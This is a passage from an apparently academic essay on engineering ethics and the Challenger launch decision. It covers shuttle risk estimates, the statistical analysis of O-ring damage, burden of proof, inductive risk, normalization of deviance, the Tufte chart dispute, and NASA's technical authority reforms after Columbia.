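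### A thousandfold gap in the estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the commission on which he sat, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

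The best evidence for a figure near 1 in 100 came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. In a later account of the inquiry, Feynman recalls that Ullian wanted a number because he had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges to let controllers destroy it if it was falling on a city. Ullian thought a risk of 1 in 100 justified the charges, but senior people at NASA told him the shuttle was too safe to need them.

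At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's engines and boosters, Feynman also asked three engineers and a manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all answered about 1 in 200. Lovingood, who had trained as an engineer, wrote that he could not quantify it. When pressed, he said he was 100 percent confident, then conceded a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

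The story involves only four people, which is little evidence about two occupations. Feynman's appendix shows that engineers also disagreed with each other about the engines. Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of engine failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated it at 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Rocketdyne's estimate was therefore about 33 times lower than Marshall's but only 10 times higher than that of NASA's management. Davis cautions that the probabilities are more complicated than Feynman or the people he interviewed indicate, and refers readers to *Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988), which argues that repeated success and gradual acclimatization change what decision-makers believe about the chance of future success. If so, people's estimates depend on what they have grown used to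 as well as on their jobs.

The shuttle's record of safe flights was little help in deciding whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of risk was right. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, a run of 24 successes would happen about 79 percent of the time, and at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 it would be almost certain. Damaged seals and cracked turbine blades were much better evidence, which is why Feynman objected to treating a safe return with eroded O-rings as proof that the erosion was safe.

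IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the low figure to the Galileo spacecraft. Galileo carried plutonium, so NASA had to estimate the risk of a launch accident. The contractor for the earliest study noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract used "engineering judgment" to replace this with 1 in 1,000 for each booster, and asked for a second calculation at 1 in 10,000. A reanalysis for the Air Force returned to the data and estimated around 1 in 100. NASA's own 1985 study then rated a fracture of the booster case or its joints at a level corresponding to 1 in 100,000.

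Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a committee of Congress that the actual risk was 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective." He too said the figure came from engineering judgment, because NASA did not think it had the statistics. So the split was not simply between engineers and managers, and "engineering judgment" here meant an estimate made without failure data, which is much less than a conclusion that meets the profession's standards. Silveira also conflated the actual risk with the design objective, which is the risk someone is willing to accept. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, told the magazine that people under political pressure had assessed risk by what they thought acceptable, without verifying the assessment.

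### What the earlier flights could have told them

On the night before the Challenger launch, nobody quantified the danger from the cold. Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), later showed that the flight records would have supported an estimate. Their introduction, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching sheet from the University of Waterloo, describes a mistake in how people on the call had looked at the evidence. They had a plot of the seven flights with damaged O-rings. The coldest of these, at 53°F, had two damaged rings, but so did one at 75°F, and the points formed a rough U that made any effect of temperature hard to see. Whoever made the plot had left out the flights without damage, believing they held no information.

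Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights. The four coldest, between 53°F and 63°F, all had damage, as did only three of the 19 flights at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250. That figure is hard to dismiss, though it somewhat overstates the evidence because the temperature cutoff was chosen after looking at the data.

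Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way to relate a probability to something that varies. Each flight had six primary O-rings in its field joints, the ones that workers assembled at the launch site, and Hancock (2020), in *Case Study*, explains that the data record how many of the six suffered erosion or blow-by, in which hot gas slips past the ring. If p is the chance of damage to any one ring and T the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the simplest version of the model is

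log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

The values that best fit the 23 flights are a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156. With these values, each ring has about a 14 percent chance of damage at 60°F and about an 82 percent chance at 31°F, the launch temperature. Damage to a primary ring does not by itself destroy a shuttle, so the statisticians also estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F.

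The estimate is uncertain because it extends a curve 22 degrees past its last data point, since no shuttle had flown below 53°F. The three men also knew by then which part had failed. However, the flight records all existed before the launch. As the usual view of engineering decisions assumes, the likelihood of failure was a question for experts, but the expertise that everyone on the call lacked was mostly in statistics.

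### Disputes about the estimate and disputes about the ceiling

Invented figures can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a delay costs $100 million and losing the vehicle and crew counts as a $5 billion loss. A manager who only weighs costs will launch if the probability of loss is below 2 percent, because the expected loss is then less than the cost of the delay. The minimum-first rule adds a ceiling on that probability, here 1 in 1,000.

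| Estimated chance of loss | Expected loss | Weighing only | Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | Launch | Launch |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | Launch | Wait |
| 13 in 100 | 650 | Wait | Wait |

The top two estimates are ones Feynman heard for the whole shuttle on an ordinary flight, and the bottom one is the statisticians' figure for the joints alone in the cold. Someone who believes the top figure and someone who believes the bottom one will disagree about launching whichever rule they follow. They need not differ about the value of a life, and more tests of cold rubber could settle their disagreement. If two people both believe 1 in 100 but one wants to launch and the other to wait, they disagree about the ceiling, which tests can't resolve. People can also disagree about how bad a delay would be, which changes the weigher's threshold but not the ceiling.

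The argument on the eve of the launch was ostensibly about the estimate of the risk. The Presidential Commission concluded that neither Thiokol's managers nor the project managers at Marshall thought the erosion of the rings was critical, and that the Marshall managers believed they had ample margin. Mulloy told the commission that NASA was already flying on the assumption that each joint had only one dependable seal, and that Thiokol's data on the cold did not change this. Nobody on the call argued that a 13 percent chance of disaster was worth taking. John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, later wrote in a memo that UPI quotes that only launch schedule pressure could explain why anyone would let such a dangerous system fly. His explanation is compatible with the commission's, because a manager under pressure can come to believe a low estimate and then never have to say how high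 a risk he would accept.

The example's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would have kept the shuttle on the ground in any weather. Dalal and his colleagues estimated the danger from the joints at 2 percent or more even at 60°F, and a study for NASA completed in 1988, reported in IEEE Spectrum, estimated the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78. Somebody had to tolerate a risk of about 1 in 100 for the shuttle to fly at all, and that is a decision about whether to have a shuttle program. A vice-president for engineering at a company that makes one component is not in a position to make that decision alone. But he can tell everyone that a particular morning is far more dangerous than the flights they have agreed to, and he can do so without an opinion on the value of space travel.

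### Having to prove that the launch was unsafe

Thiokol's engineers could not offer any estimate of the risk. Lund told Presidential Commission investigators that the earlier erosion had not been a major concern, but that he was worried about the unknown because "we just don't know how much further we can go" below about 51°F or 53°F. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his fears, he said he could not, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

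When evidence about a risk is thin, the right decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the highest acceptable risk for a shuttle launch is 1 in 100, and the evidence shows only that the risk is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5. Neither side can prove its case, so the shuttle waits if those who want to launch must show that the risk is below the limit, and flies if those who want to wait must show that it is above. With good data, the burden of proof would hardly matter, because one side or the other could meet it.

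Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were fit to fly, but Lund said this burden reversed on the night of the call. Mulloy had rejected his reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, had said he was appalled by the recommendation, which made Lund wonder what he had missed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said. When Rogers asked if he had honestly believed that this was his duty, Lund replied that "the roles kind of switched" and that he should have noticed, but it took him several days to see it. Boisjoly noticed at the time and recalled a colleague's summary that they had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe. Feynman suggested to Boisjoly that no such proof was possible because five of the seals had not failed, and Boisjoly agreed.

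Nobody at NASA had announced a new rule. Hardy said on the call that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so Thiokol kept its power to stop the flight throughout. According to UPI, Mulloy told the Thiokol engineers to prove their case with hard data. A careful official should demand this of a contractor who claims that a rocket is ready, but the same demand makes the flight more dangerous when the contractor says that it is not ready. Lund may have missed the change because the questions sounded like those he had answered before every other launch.

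The burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. In the worked example, a wrong launch (5,000) is 50 times as bad as a needless delay (100), so it makes sense to count doubts against launching. Mason treated the missing calculation as a reason for managers to decide, but it was a better reason to wait. The burden should be reversed for a rescue flight to a crew running out of air, because delay would kill people. The burden also needs a limit. To show from flight experience alone that the risk of loss is below 1 in 1,000, with the usual 95 percent confidence, NASA would need about 3,000 flights without a loss. Anyone who demands proof of safety therefore has to accept other kinds of evidence, such as tests of parts and an understanding of how they fail, and say how much is enough.

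### Whether engineers can supply facts without values

Deciding how much evidence is enough makes it hard to divide the work so that engineers find the facts and somebody else supplies the values. The philosopher Richard Rudner described this difficulty in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People rightly want more certainty about the drug. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from evidence that doesn't prove it.

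By Rudner's argument, an engineer facing the launch figures above, a loss of 5,000 if the seals fail and a cost of 100 for a delay, should say "the seals will hold" only if she is at least 98 percent sure. For an unmanned rocket with a cheap payload, where the loss might be 200, 50 percent would be enough. The same test results could justify the statement in the second case but not in the first. An engineer who tells her manager that the seals are safe has therefore already judged how bad a failure would be, perhaps without noticing. If Rudner is right, her report is not a bare fact to which the manager can add the organization's values.

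Richard Jeffrey gave the main reply in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956). He argued that a scientist's job is to say how probable hypotheses are, not to accept or reject them. People who have to act can then combine those probabilities with the consequences of error. He added that a scientist could not sensibly set a standard of acceptance, because people will use the same finding for different purposes with different stakes. On this view, Thiokol's engineers should have reported something like "a 13 percent chance of failure at 31°F" and let others decide whether that was safe.

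Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 13 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 13 percent, and she might be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. That seems right about a person's private beliefs, but it is less convincing about a number in an engineering report, which usually rests on many smaller decisions to treat something as settled.

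Heather Douglas revived the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) by looking at those smaller decisions. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumors. A scientist has to classify such borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability. Feynman describes a close parallel in the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Anyone who then asked for the failure rate would have received a figure that was correct by NASA's definition but already depended on a judgment about acceptable risk. The plot that left out the undamaged flights had a similar flaw, though probably by accident.

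Douglas distinguishes between using values to decide how much evidence to require, which she thinks is unavoidable, and using them as if they were evidence, which she rejects. An engineer may demand more tests because a crew is on board, but a contract being up for renewal gives a manager no reason to believe that the seals will hold. Similarly, a design objective of 1 in 100,000 is not evidence that the design has met it.

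Jeffrey's advice remains the best practice where engineers can follow it. A probability with a range and a plain statement of what the engineers counted as a failure reveal much more of the decision than the word "safe" does. But on the night of the call the engineers had no probability to report, and they had to say either yes or no. In such cases the people who will act on the answer need to tell the engineers how bad each kind of mistake would be, or accept the engineers' own view of it. The argument from inductive risk shows that a manager cannot take over the question of acceptable risk merely by asking his engineers for the facts, though it does not show that engineers should set the level themselves.

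### Accepting a risk that falls on other people

Even Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he had seen managers do this at many companies. He was surely correct about risks to a company's own money, because owners give managers the authority to risk it. It is much less clear where a manager at Thiokol would get the authority to accept a danger to seven people who did not work for him.

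Engineering knowledge does not confer that authority either. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. The engineer's position is stronger in one respect, because refusing a risk on someone's behalf usually takes less authority than imposing one. If Lund had stopped the launch without asking the crew, they would at worst have spent a few more days on the ground, and the delay would have hurt mainly NASA and Thiokol. By approving it without asking them, he helped expose them to a danger they had no chance to refuse. This difference supports letting engineers veto a launch but not order one. The argument is weaker when a refusal also harms people, as it would on the rescue flight.

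Feynman partly agreed that astronauts accept danger when they take the job. He compared them to test pilots, who "should know their risks", and said that we honor them for their courage. But people consent to a risk as it is described to them. Someone who has agreed to fly on a machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing her has not agreed to a 13 in 100 chance. Feynman thought the most serious consequence of management's figures was that they encouraged ordinary citizens to board the shuttle as if it were an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, one of the seven people on Challenger, was a schoolteacher. He suspected that she was closer to an awareness of the true risk than NASA's management would have had people believe, which is to her credit but does not justify the figures.

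UPI reports that Sally Ride, who had flown on the shuttle twice and sat on the commission, told a journalist she would not fly again until NASA had resolved the safety problems with the joints. She said this after seven people had died, so it cannot show what the Challenger crew would have chosen. They might have flown, since test pilots knowingly take large risks and a crew that had trained for months would have had its own reasons to go. The objection to the decision still holds, because the people who made it had no grounds for assuming the crew agreed and could easily have asked.

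When a risk falls on too many people to ask them all, such as those living under the shuttle's flight path or the public exposed to a dangerous AI model, someone they can hold to account should decide whether to accept it for them. The United States had recognized this for plutonium. According to IEEE Spectrum, the directive that led to the Galileo estimates required the president or the director of the White House science office to examine the safety of any launch of nuclear material before approving it. But a project manager's waiver had been enough to accept the danger that the O-rings posed to the crew.

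Representatives of the public also depend on engineers, because they can accept a risk only if someone has described it to them. Feynman argued that NASA owed honest figures to the citizens who paid for it, even if the government then withdrew its support, so that those citizens could decide how to use their limited resources. An agency that reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 when its engineers believe it is 1 in 100 has in effect made that decision for them.

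## How engineers and managers reach decisions in practice

The arguments about Lund and Mason draw on one evening, which cannot show how engineers and managers usually make decisions. Davis (1998) studied how the two groups work together on more ordinary decisions at ten companies. He drew up one questionnaire for engineers and another for managers, and used the results to test his philosophical account of engineering. Many of the hard choices in engineering ethics courses, such as whether to defy a boss, might never arise if technical information passed more reliably between engineers and managers, so he also studied where their communication breaks down and made nine recommendations for changing organizations.

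Davis reported that engineers and managers would sometimes compromise quality but not safety. *Ethical challenges in a technological environment*, a reply that draws on a case study of a commercial airline, objects that people always compromise safety, in the sense of putting lives at risk, and negotiate only how far. The two claims can be reconciled because they use "compromise" differently. An engineer who accepts a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster because it meets her minimum standard for safety has compromised safety in the reply's sense but not in Davis's. Someone who tells an interviewer "we never sacrifice safety" therefore reveals little unless she also states her minimum.

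Ten companies are a small sample of a large and poorly defined occupation. Davis later noted that the National Science Board counted about 1.6 million college graduates in American engineering jobs in 2013, while the census counted about 2.1 million engineers in 2015, and that it is unclear which count is right. People may also describe their own conduct generously in interviews, and even honest answers can mislead. An interviewer who visited Thiokol in 1985 might well have heard that its engineers had a working veto on safety. Kilminster and Hardy both said as much on the night of the call, and probably meant it, yet the engineers lost that veto within hours of first seriously using it. It would be better to examine what happened when engineers objected and heeding them was expensive.

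The reply to Davis also raises the possibility that moral problems can arise when managers and engineers share an understanding, as well as when their understandings differ. If so, a company where the two groups rarely disagree might be safe, or both groups might have stopped noticing a danger.

### How damaged seals became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that an understanding shared by engineers and managers led to the loss of the shuttle. She reconstructed how those who worked on the boosters had judged the O-rings over several years, and concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people inside an organization come to accept as normal something that outsiders would regard as a clear departure from its standards. In a passage quoted by Times Higher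 Education, she writes that managers and engineers together constructed the belief that the joints were an acceptable risk.

The damage came in steps, and at each step somebody had a reasonable explanation for it.

| Date of flight | What engineers found afterward | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded one of 16 rings by 0.053 inches | Hot gas had blown through a hole in the putty at that spot |
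| August 1984 | Soot lay behind a primary ring | Gas had passed the ring only briefly, so the problem limited itself |
| January 1985 | Blackened grease lay behind two primary rings after record cold | A stronger leak test had made some blow-by more likely, though Boisjoly suspected the cold |
| Later in 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had burned through, with 0.171 inches of erosion | A hair or a piece of lint had probably kept the ring from sealing |
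| January 1986 | Gas had eroded rings at three joints | The erosion was within experience, and the leak test made it likely |

Engineers judged later O-ring damage against the 0.053 inches found on the first damaged ring, and anything smaller was "within the experience base". They might instead have treated that first damage as evidence against the design. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

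This history reveals a weakness in the rule about small steps, which was the best argument for calling the launch an engineering decision. Suppose engineers will accept damage up to 20 percent worse than the worst they have already seen. Starting from 0.053 inches of erosion, they would accept 0.064, then 0.076, then 0.092. No single step looks reckless, but the third exceeds 0.09 inches, the most erosion that the booster engineers thought possible on a ring that had sealed properly. The rule therefore also needs a fixed limit that nobody raises merely because the last flight returned safely. The Challenger launch still broke the rule, because going from 53°F to 29°F was not a small step. But engineers who followed the rule could have accepted much of the earlier damage.

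Vaughan argues that NASA's organization contributed to the engineers' drift. She describes a "culture of production", which rewarded keeping to the schedule, and "structural secrecy", in which the organization's divisions kept people from seeing all the relevant information. Both reinforced judgments that the engineers had made honestly. Safety officials were poorly placed to correct those judgments because they relied on the booster group's own description of the problem.

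Managers sometimes overruled engineers. After August 1984, engineers at both NASA and Thiokol recommended testing the joints for leaks at 200 pounds per square inch, because putty could hide a faulty ring at lower pressures. According to Boisjoly's later account, managers at both organizations chose 100 for the nozzle joints, and the weaker test then missed the ring that burned through. Boisjoly was not a neutral witness, but the episode suggests that engineers and managers had somewhat less in common than Vaughan's general account implies.

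### Why the case against launching looked weak

Lynch and Kline (2000), in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, use Vaughan's evidence to challenge how textbooks teach the Challenger launch decision. Larry Wear of the Marshall center said that all thirty-four people on the prelaunch call had trained and worked as engineers, and that there were no "pure management people" among them. If he was right, managers' failure to understand engineers cannot explain the decision.

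NASA expected a good engineering argument to include numbers. When Boisjoly said that the cold was "away from goodness", he was making what people at NASA called "an emotional argument". According to Vaughan, those who demanded that he quantify his concerns were holding him to the standards of his own technical culture.

Thiokol had conflicting evidence about how cold affected the seals. The worst blow-by had occurred on the coldest flight, but the second worst had occurred on the warmest, at 75°F. Four test motors had fired on the ground with rings at about 47°F to 50°F, and their seals had held. Arnie Thompson, the other engineer who argued hardest against launching, had squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, as the joint moves at ignition. The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. This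 alarming result came from a test without the gas pressure that might help push a ring into place, and the test motors suggested that the pressure did help.

McDonald also accidentally weakened the case against launching. He remarked that the cold would affect the primary ring more than the backup, because the leak test pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove. He wanted people to allow for this when they chose a minimum temperature. Others understood him to mean that the backup ring would be in position to seal if the primary one failed. That was one of Mason's reasons for thinking the launch safe.

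Thiokol's managers could therefore believe that they had answered the engineers by the engineers' own standards. Lynch and Kline also disagree with *Engineering Ethics* about Mason's call for a management decision. They think he was following an established, if often informal, practice in which experienced engineers who were also managers settled a technical question when the others could not agree. Kilminster explained that when people differ but the customer wants a single engineering opinion, someone has to hear both sides and make a judgment. Another Thiokol manager, Larry Sayer, recalled that Lund turned to the people who had put the data together and seemed to be looking for help, and that nobody spoke.

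On this reading, Mason was following an existing rule when he said that night that the missing calculation called for judgment. Thiokol expected its engineers to offer proof, and only managers had the authority to use judgment when proof was lacking. Lynch and Kline suggest that this division may have been the main structural problem. The rule was perverse even though it was customary. It also assumed that the engineers really disagreed with one another, but they could equally have been silent because they had run out of arguments or thought that their bosses had already decided.

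Vaughan found that NASA questioned every contractor's recommendation hard, whether it was for or against a launch, so the burden of proof could have shifted without anyone deciding to shift it. This makes NASA's officials look less cynical, but treating both kinds of recommendation alike was still unsound, because a needless delay was far less bad than losing the crew.

The best evidence for the managers' point of view comes from Hans Mark, NASA's deputy director until six months before the Challenger accident. He took part in twelve decisions on whether to launch a shuttle, and every time some engineers objected because they feared a part would fail catastrophically. NASA sometimes delayed and sometimes went ahead, and before Challenger it had never lost a shuttle in flight. If a single objection could stop a launch, the shuttle might never have flown. And when engineers object before every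 flight, managers can learn almost nothing from the objections about which flight is dangerous.

But Mark's experience concerns individual engineers, whereas the recommendation on the eve of the launch came formally from Thiokol and was supported by its vice-president for engineering. Lynch and Kline note that Thiokol had previously advised NASA to launch and was now advising against it. That reversal was unusual evidence, and the people on the call had good reason to give it more weight than another worried engineer's prediction.

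### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blames Thiokol's engineers for the weakness of their case. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he notes that they sent NASA 13 charts, none of which compared O-ring damage with temperature across all the flights. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. Tufte drew the graph he thought they should have shown, plotting a damage score against temperature for each flight. The flight at 53°F scores 11, and the one at 75°F scores only 4 because it had blow-by but no erosion. He claims that no one who saw this graph would have dared to launch in such cold.

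Boisjoly and three co-authors published a reply, and their strongest point is that the engineers could not have drawn the graph because they did not have the temperatures. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at each launch and much other information that might help explain the damage, but he received none of it. The engineers knew the estimated ring temperatures for only the two flights on their charts. This is hard to reconcile with the statisticians' account, in which people on the call had a plot of all seven damaged flights, and Tufte's own count of the charts supports Boisjoly.

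The reply also argues that Tufte measured the wrong thing. The engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would fail to seal at all and let hot gas straight through, whereas Tufte's score adds together erosion, heating and blow-by. After the flight at 53°F, the grease behind the rings was black over 80 degrees of arc on one joint and 110 degrees on another. After the flight at 75°F, it was light gray over 30 to 40 degrees. To an engineer who had seen both, the warm flight was a weak counterexample, because far less gas had passed its rings. However, this difference in color and extent was easy to overlook in a discussion that treated blow-by as either present or absent.

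Another objection is that Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. On one flight, for example, the rings were at 53°F but the air at launch was at 64°F. The mistake matters less than it seems, because that flight would still be among the four coldest if plotted at 64°F. All four had damage, while most of the warmer flights had none.

According to Boisjoly and his co-authors, the engineers argued only that nobody should launch so far outside the conditions in which the shuttle had already flown, and that flight experience counted for more than ground tests. They were not trying to prove that cold causes blow-by, and knew that their two useful data points were too few to do so. They did not need a graph to make their argument. The engineers thought that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the cause of the seal problems. But Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters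 on those problems on 19 August 1985, and NASA had decided to keep flying while engineers worked on a new design, since waiting would have meant a delay of about two years. The engineers believed they had already lost that argument, so they asked for a temperature limit instead.

The reply refutes the charge that the engineers had the evidence and failed to display it, but it does not show that the missing graph was unimportant. The temperatures were on record, and someone who had them could have noticed that nearly all the undamaged flights were warm. The failure was largely in communication between the people who had the records and the people who knew why they mattered, the sort of breakdown Davis hoped to prevent. Tufte is probably too confident that the graph would have stopped the launch. Mason and Mulloy thought that the backup ring would seal even if the primary ring moved slowly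 in the cold, and a graph of past damage would not have shown otherwise.

### Whether a social explanation excuses anyone

In his essay "Ain't Nobody Here But Us Social Forces", Davis resists the conclusion that nobody in particular was responsible if everyone followed familiar procedures and made judgments that seemed reasonable at the time. The title echoes an old joke in which a thief hiding in a henhouse calls out, "Ain't nobody here but us chickens."

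Before Vaughan's book appeared, Davis had described the launch decision as the result of a normal social process. As Lynch and Kline note, he thought Lund was not careless, ignorant, incompetent, weak-willed or self-deceiving. He and Vaughan mainly disagree about what the process was. Davis thinks Lund moved from an engineer's role to a manager's, while Vaughan thinks Lund and his colleagues kept reasoning as engineers in a technical culture that had slowly come to accept damaged seals.

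A standard still applies when we can explain why someone fell short of it. If a surgeon leaves a sponge in a patient after a shift that would exhaust anyone, the shift explains the mistake and gives the hospital a reason to change its schedules, but the surgeon still had a duty to count the sponges. On Davis's account, Lund's duty came from the practice of engineering, which is itself a social force and was supposed to counter the others.

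But Vaughan's account does change what Lund had a duty to do. If he had knowingly traded safety for a contract, the paramountcy clause would plainly have required him to stop. If he sincerely believed that the engineers had not proved their case, the clause alone would not have corrected him, because he could think he was obeying it. He needed to see that asking for proof of danger was the wrong test. Davis can still say that a competent engineer should have seen this, and Lund later agreed that he should have noticed the change. But poor engineering judgment under pressure is a milder charge than abandoning engineering judgment, and it applies to some extent to everyone who had accepted the earlier damage.

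Vaughan is wary of blaming individuals, because a scapegoat distracts from the causes that would affect whoever held the job next. She also doubts that restructuring an organization can reliably prevent such mistakes, since it may damage parts that work well. Lynch and Kline reply that her view would leave reform to sociologists and other outsiders. They think engineers themselves can learn to notice drift while it is still fairly easy to reverse.

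### Teaching engineers to notice drift

Most teaching cases begin too late to show how engineers and managers reach decisions, because the engineer already knows that something is wrong and only has to decide whether to defy her boss. Lynch and Kline discuss the case of Jay, whose test results favor one chemical catalyst. His boss believes another is better and orders him to work the math backward to support that belief. Students choose from a list of options, such as writing the report or refusing to sign it. Most choose "other" and try to come up with something better, such as quietly running the tests again.

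Lynch and Kline think students who do this are doing what good engineers do, though some teachers might see it as dodging the moral question. Lynch and Kline would rewrite such cases to include the project's history, its routines and the people involved, without pointing out where the problem lies. Students would have to find the problem, argue in writing for a solution, and play the parts of other people, including the boss. They would also learn to ask what an early decision will permit later, whether a series of small changes is leading to danger, and whether colleagues are ignoring a judgment only because it has no number attached.

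Lynch and Kline apply the approach to the DC-10 airliner. In a ground test in 1970, a cargo door blew open and part of the cabin floor collapsed, which threatened the control lines running through it. In 1972 a door came off in flight near Detroit, but the pilots managed to land. Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at the subcontractor Convair, then wrote a memo urging his firm to press the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, for a redesign. His managers refused because the contract made Convair responsible for design changes at that stage. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost a cargo door after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

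Lynch and Kline want students to discuss more than whether Applegate should have gone to the newspapers. Engineers often help negotiate contracts, and one who read this contract early might have seen that it would make reporting a flaw expensive for the reporting firm. The lesson is useful because it gives an engineer something to do before lives depend on her courage. However, Lynch and Kline only propose this kind of teaching and do not test whether students who receive it notice more at work.

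The DC-10 case also shows that the older picture of managers overruling engineers is sometimes right. Managers rejected Applegate's technical recommendation about safety largely for financial reasons. Lynch and Kline accept that such cases exist but suspect they are rarer and less clear-cut than textbooks suggest. Two famous disasters and Davis's ten companies are not enough evidence to establish how common they are.

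### People, roles and standards

Vaughan's evidence shows that engineering judgment and management judgment cannot be separated by sorting people into engineers and managers. Wear, Mason and Lund were all engineers, and knowing who had trained as one would not have helped anyone predict who would support the launch. Davis has a different reason to avoid sorting people this way. He came to see engineering as the study of how to make people and things work better together, and on that view an engineer is not acting as a manager just by thinking about people.

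A weaker distinction between engineering and management roles still holds. Kilminster was waiting for someone to speak for engineering, and it mattered that Lund held the post responsible for that answer. But giving an engineer the role does not ensure that he will reason well in it. Lund may have believed he was still doing his job when he changed his answer.

The distinction between engineering and management judgment is most defensible as one between standards of reasoning, but the story of the two hats draws it in the wrong place. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the clearest conflict was between two standards that could both reasonably be called engineering. One was to act on numbers and distrust impressions, and the other was not to risk lives in conditions far outside those already tried. The first is an excellent rule for deciding what to believe about a seal, but the second is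 better for deciding whether to launch when nobody yet knows what to believe.

NASA had made the clearest management judgment five months earlier, when it weighed the danger from the seals against a two-year delay and chose to keep flying. That was the time to ask whether managers were entitled to accept that risk, and on whose behalf. By the night of the call, the people involved were asking about temperature instead, and the earlier decision had shaped what they considered normal.

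## Formal authority for engineers in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear regulation

Thiokol's engineers could stop a launch only if their managers deferred to them, and Lund's boss wanted a different answer. Three US agencies have written rules that give engineers a firmer position. NASA requires the agreement of engineers who work outside a program before that program can fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets engineers employed by manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, offers a formal review to employees who disagree with its positions.

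### What the Columbia board recommended

NASA wrote its rules after losing a second shuttle. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Engineers who feared serious damage wanted pictures of the wing taken in orbit, but mission managers did not try to get them. Investigators found that the engineers had been left to prove the shuttle was in danger, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had noticed too late.

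The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found managers and engineers who were overconfident and who deferred to cumbersome regulations rather than to the fundamentals of safety. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, unlike the "silent safety" system that failed before Challenger. The shuttle program also controlled its own technical requirements, so the people who needed an exception could grant it themselves, as Mulloy had done with the O-rings. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quotes.

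The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and every waiver to them. The board wanted the authority to be funded directly by NASA headquarters and to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had to produce a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle could fly again.

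This design moves a decision to people who gain nothing from a launch. The case for it doesn't depend on engineers reasoning better than managers, since the board had just criticized both.

### From one central authority to three

NASA first set up an Independent Technical Authority in the office of its chief engineer, who gave named engineers authority over particular systems and disciplines. The task group that checked NASA's preparations for returning to flight concluded that this arrangement took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control and met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report published by SpaceRef.

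NASA soon replaced this arrangement. By September 2007 it was training its staff in the new one, which it wrote into its general rules for spaceflight projects. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe two separate lines of command that meet only at the administrator, the head of the agency. The programmatic line runs the missions and is responsible for their cost and schedule. The institutional line includes NASA's field centers and three technical authorities, one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medicine.

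The replacement put most of the engineers who hold this authority back at the centers, close to the projects they check. They probably know more about a design than a small office in Washington would. But the centers depend on the programs for much of their work, so these engineers are less independent than the ones the board proposed, whom headquarters would have funded.

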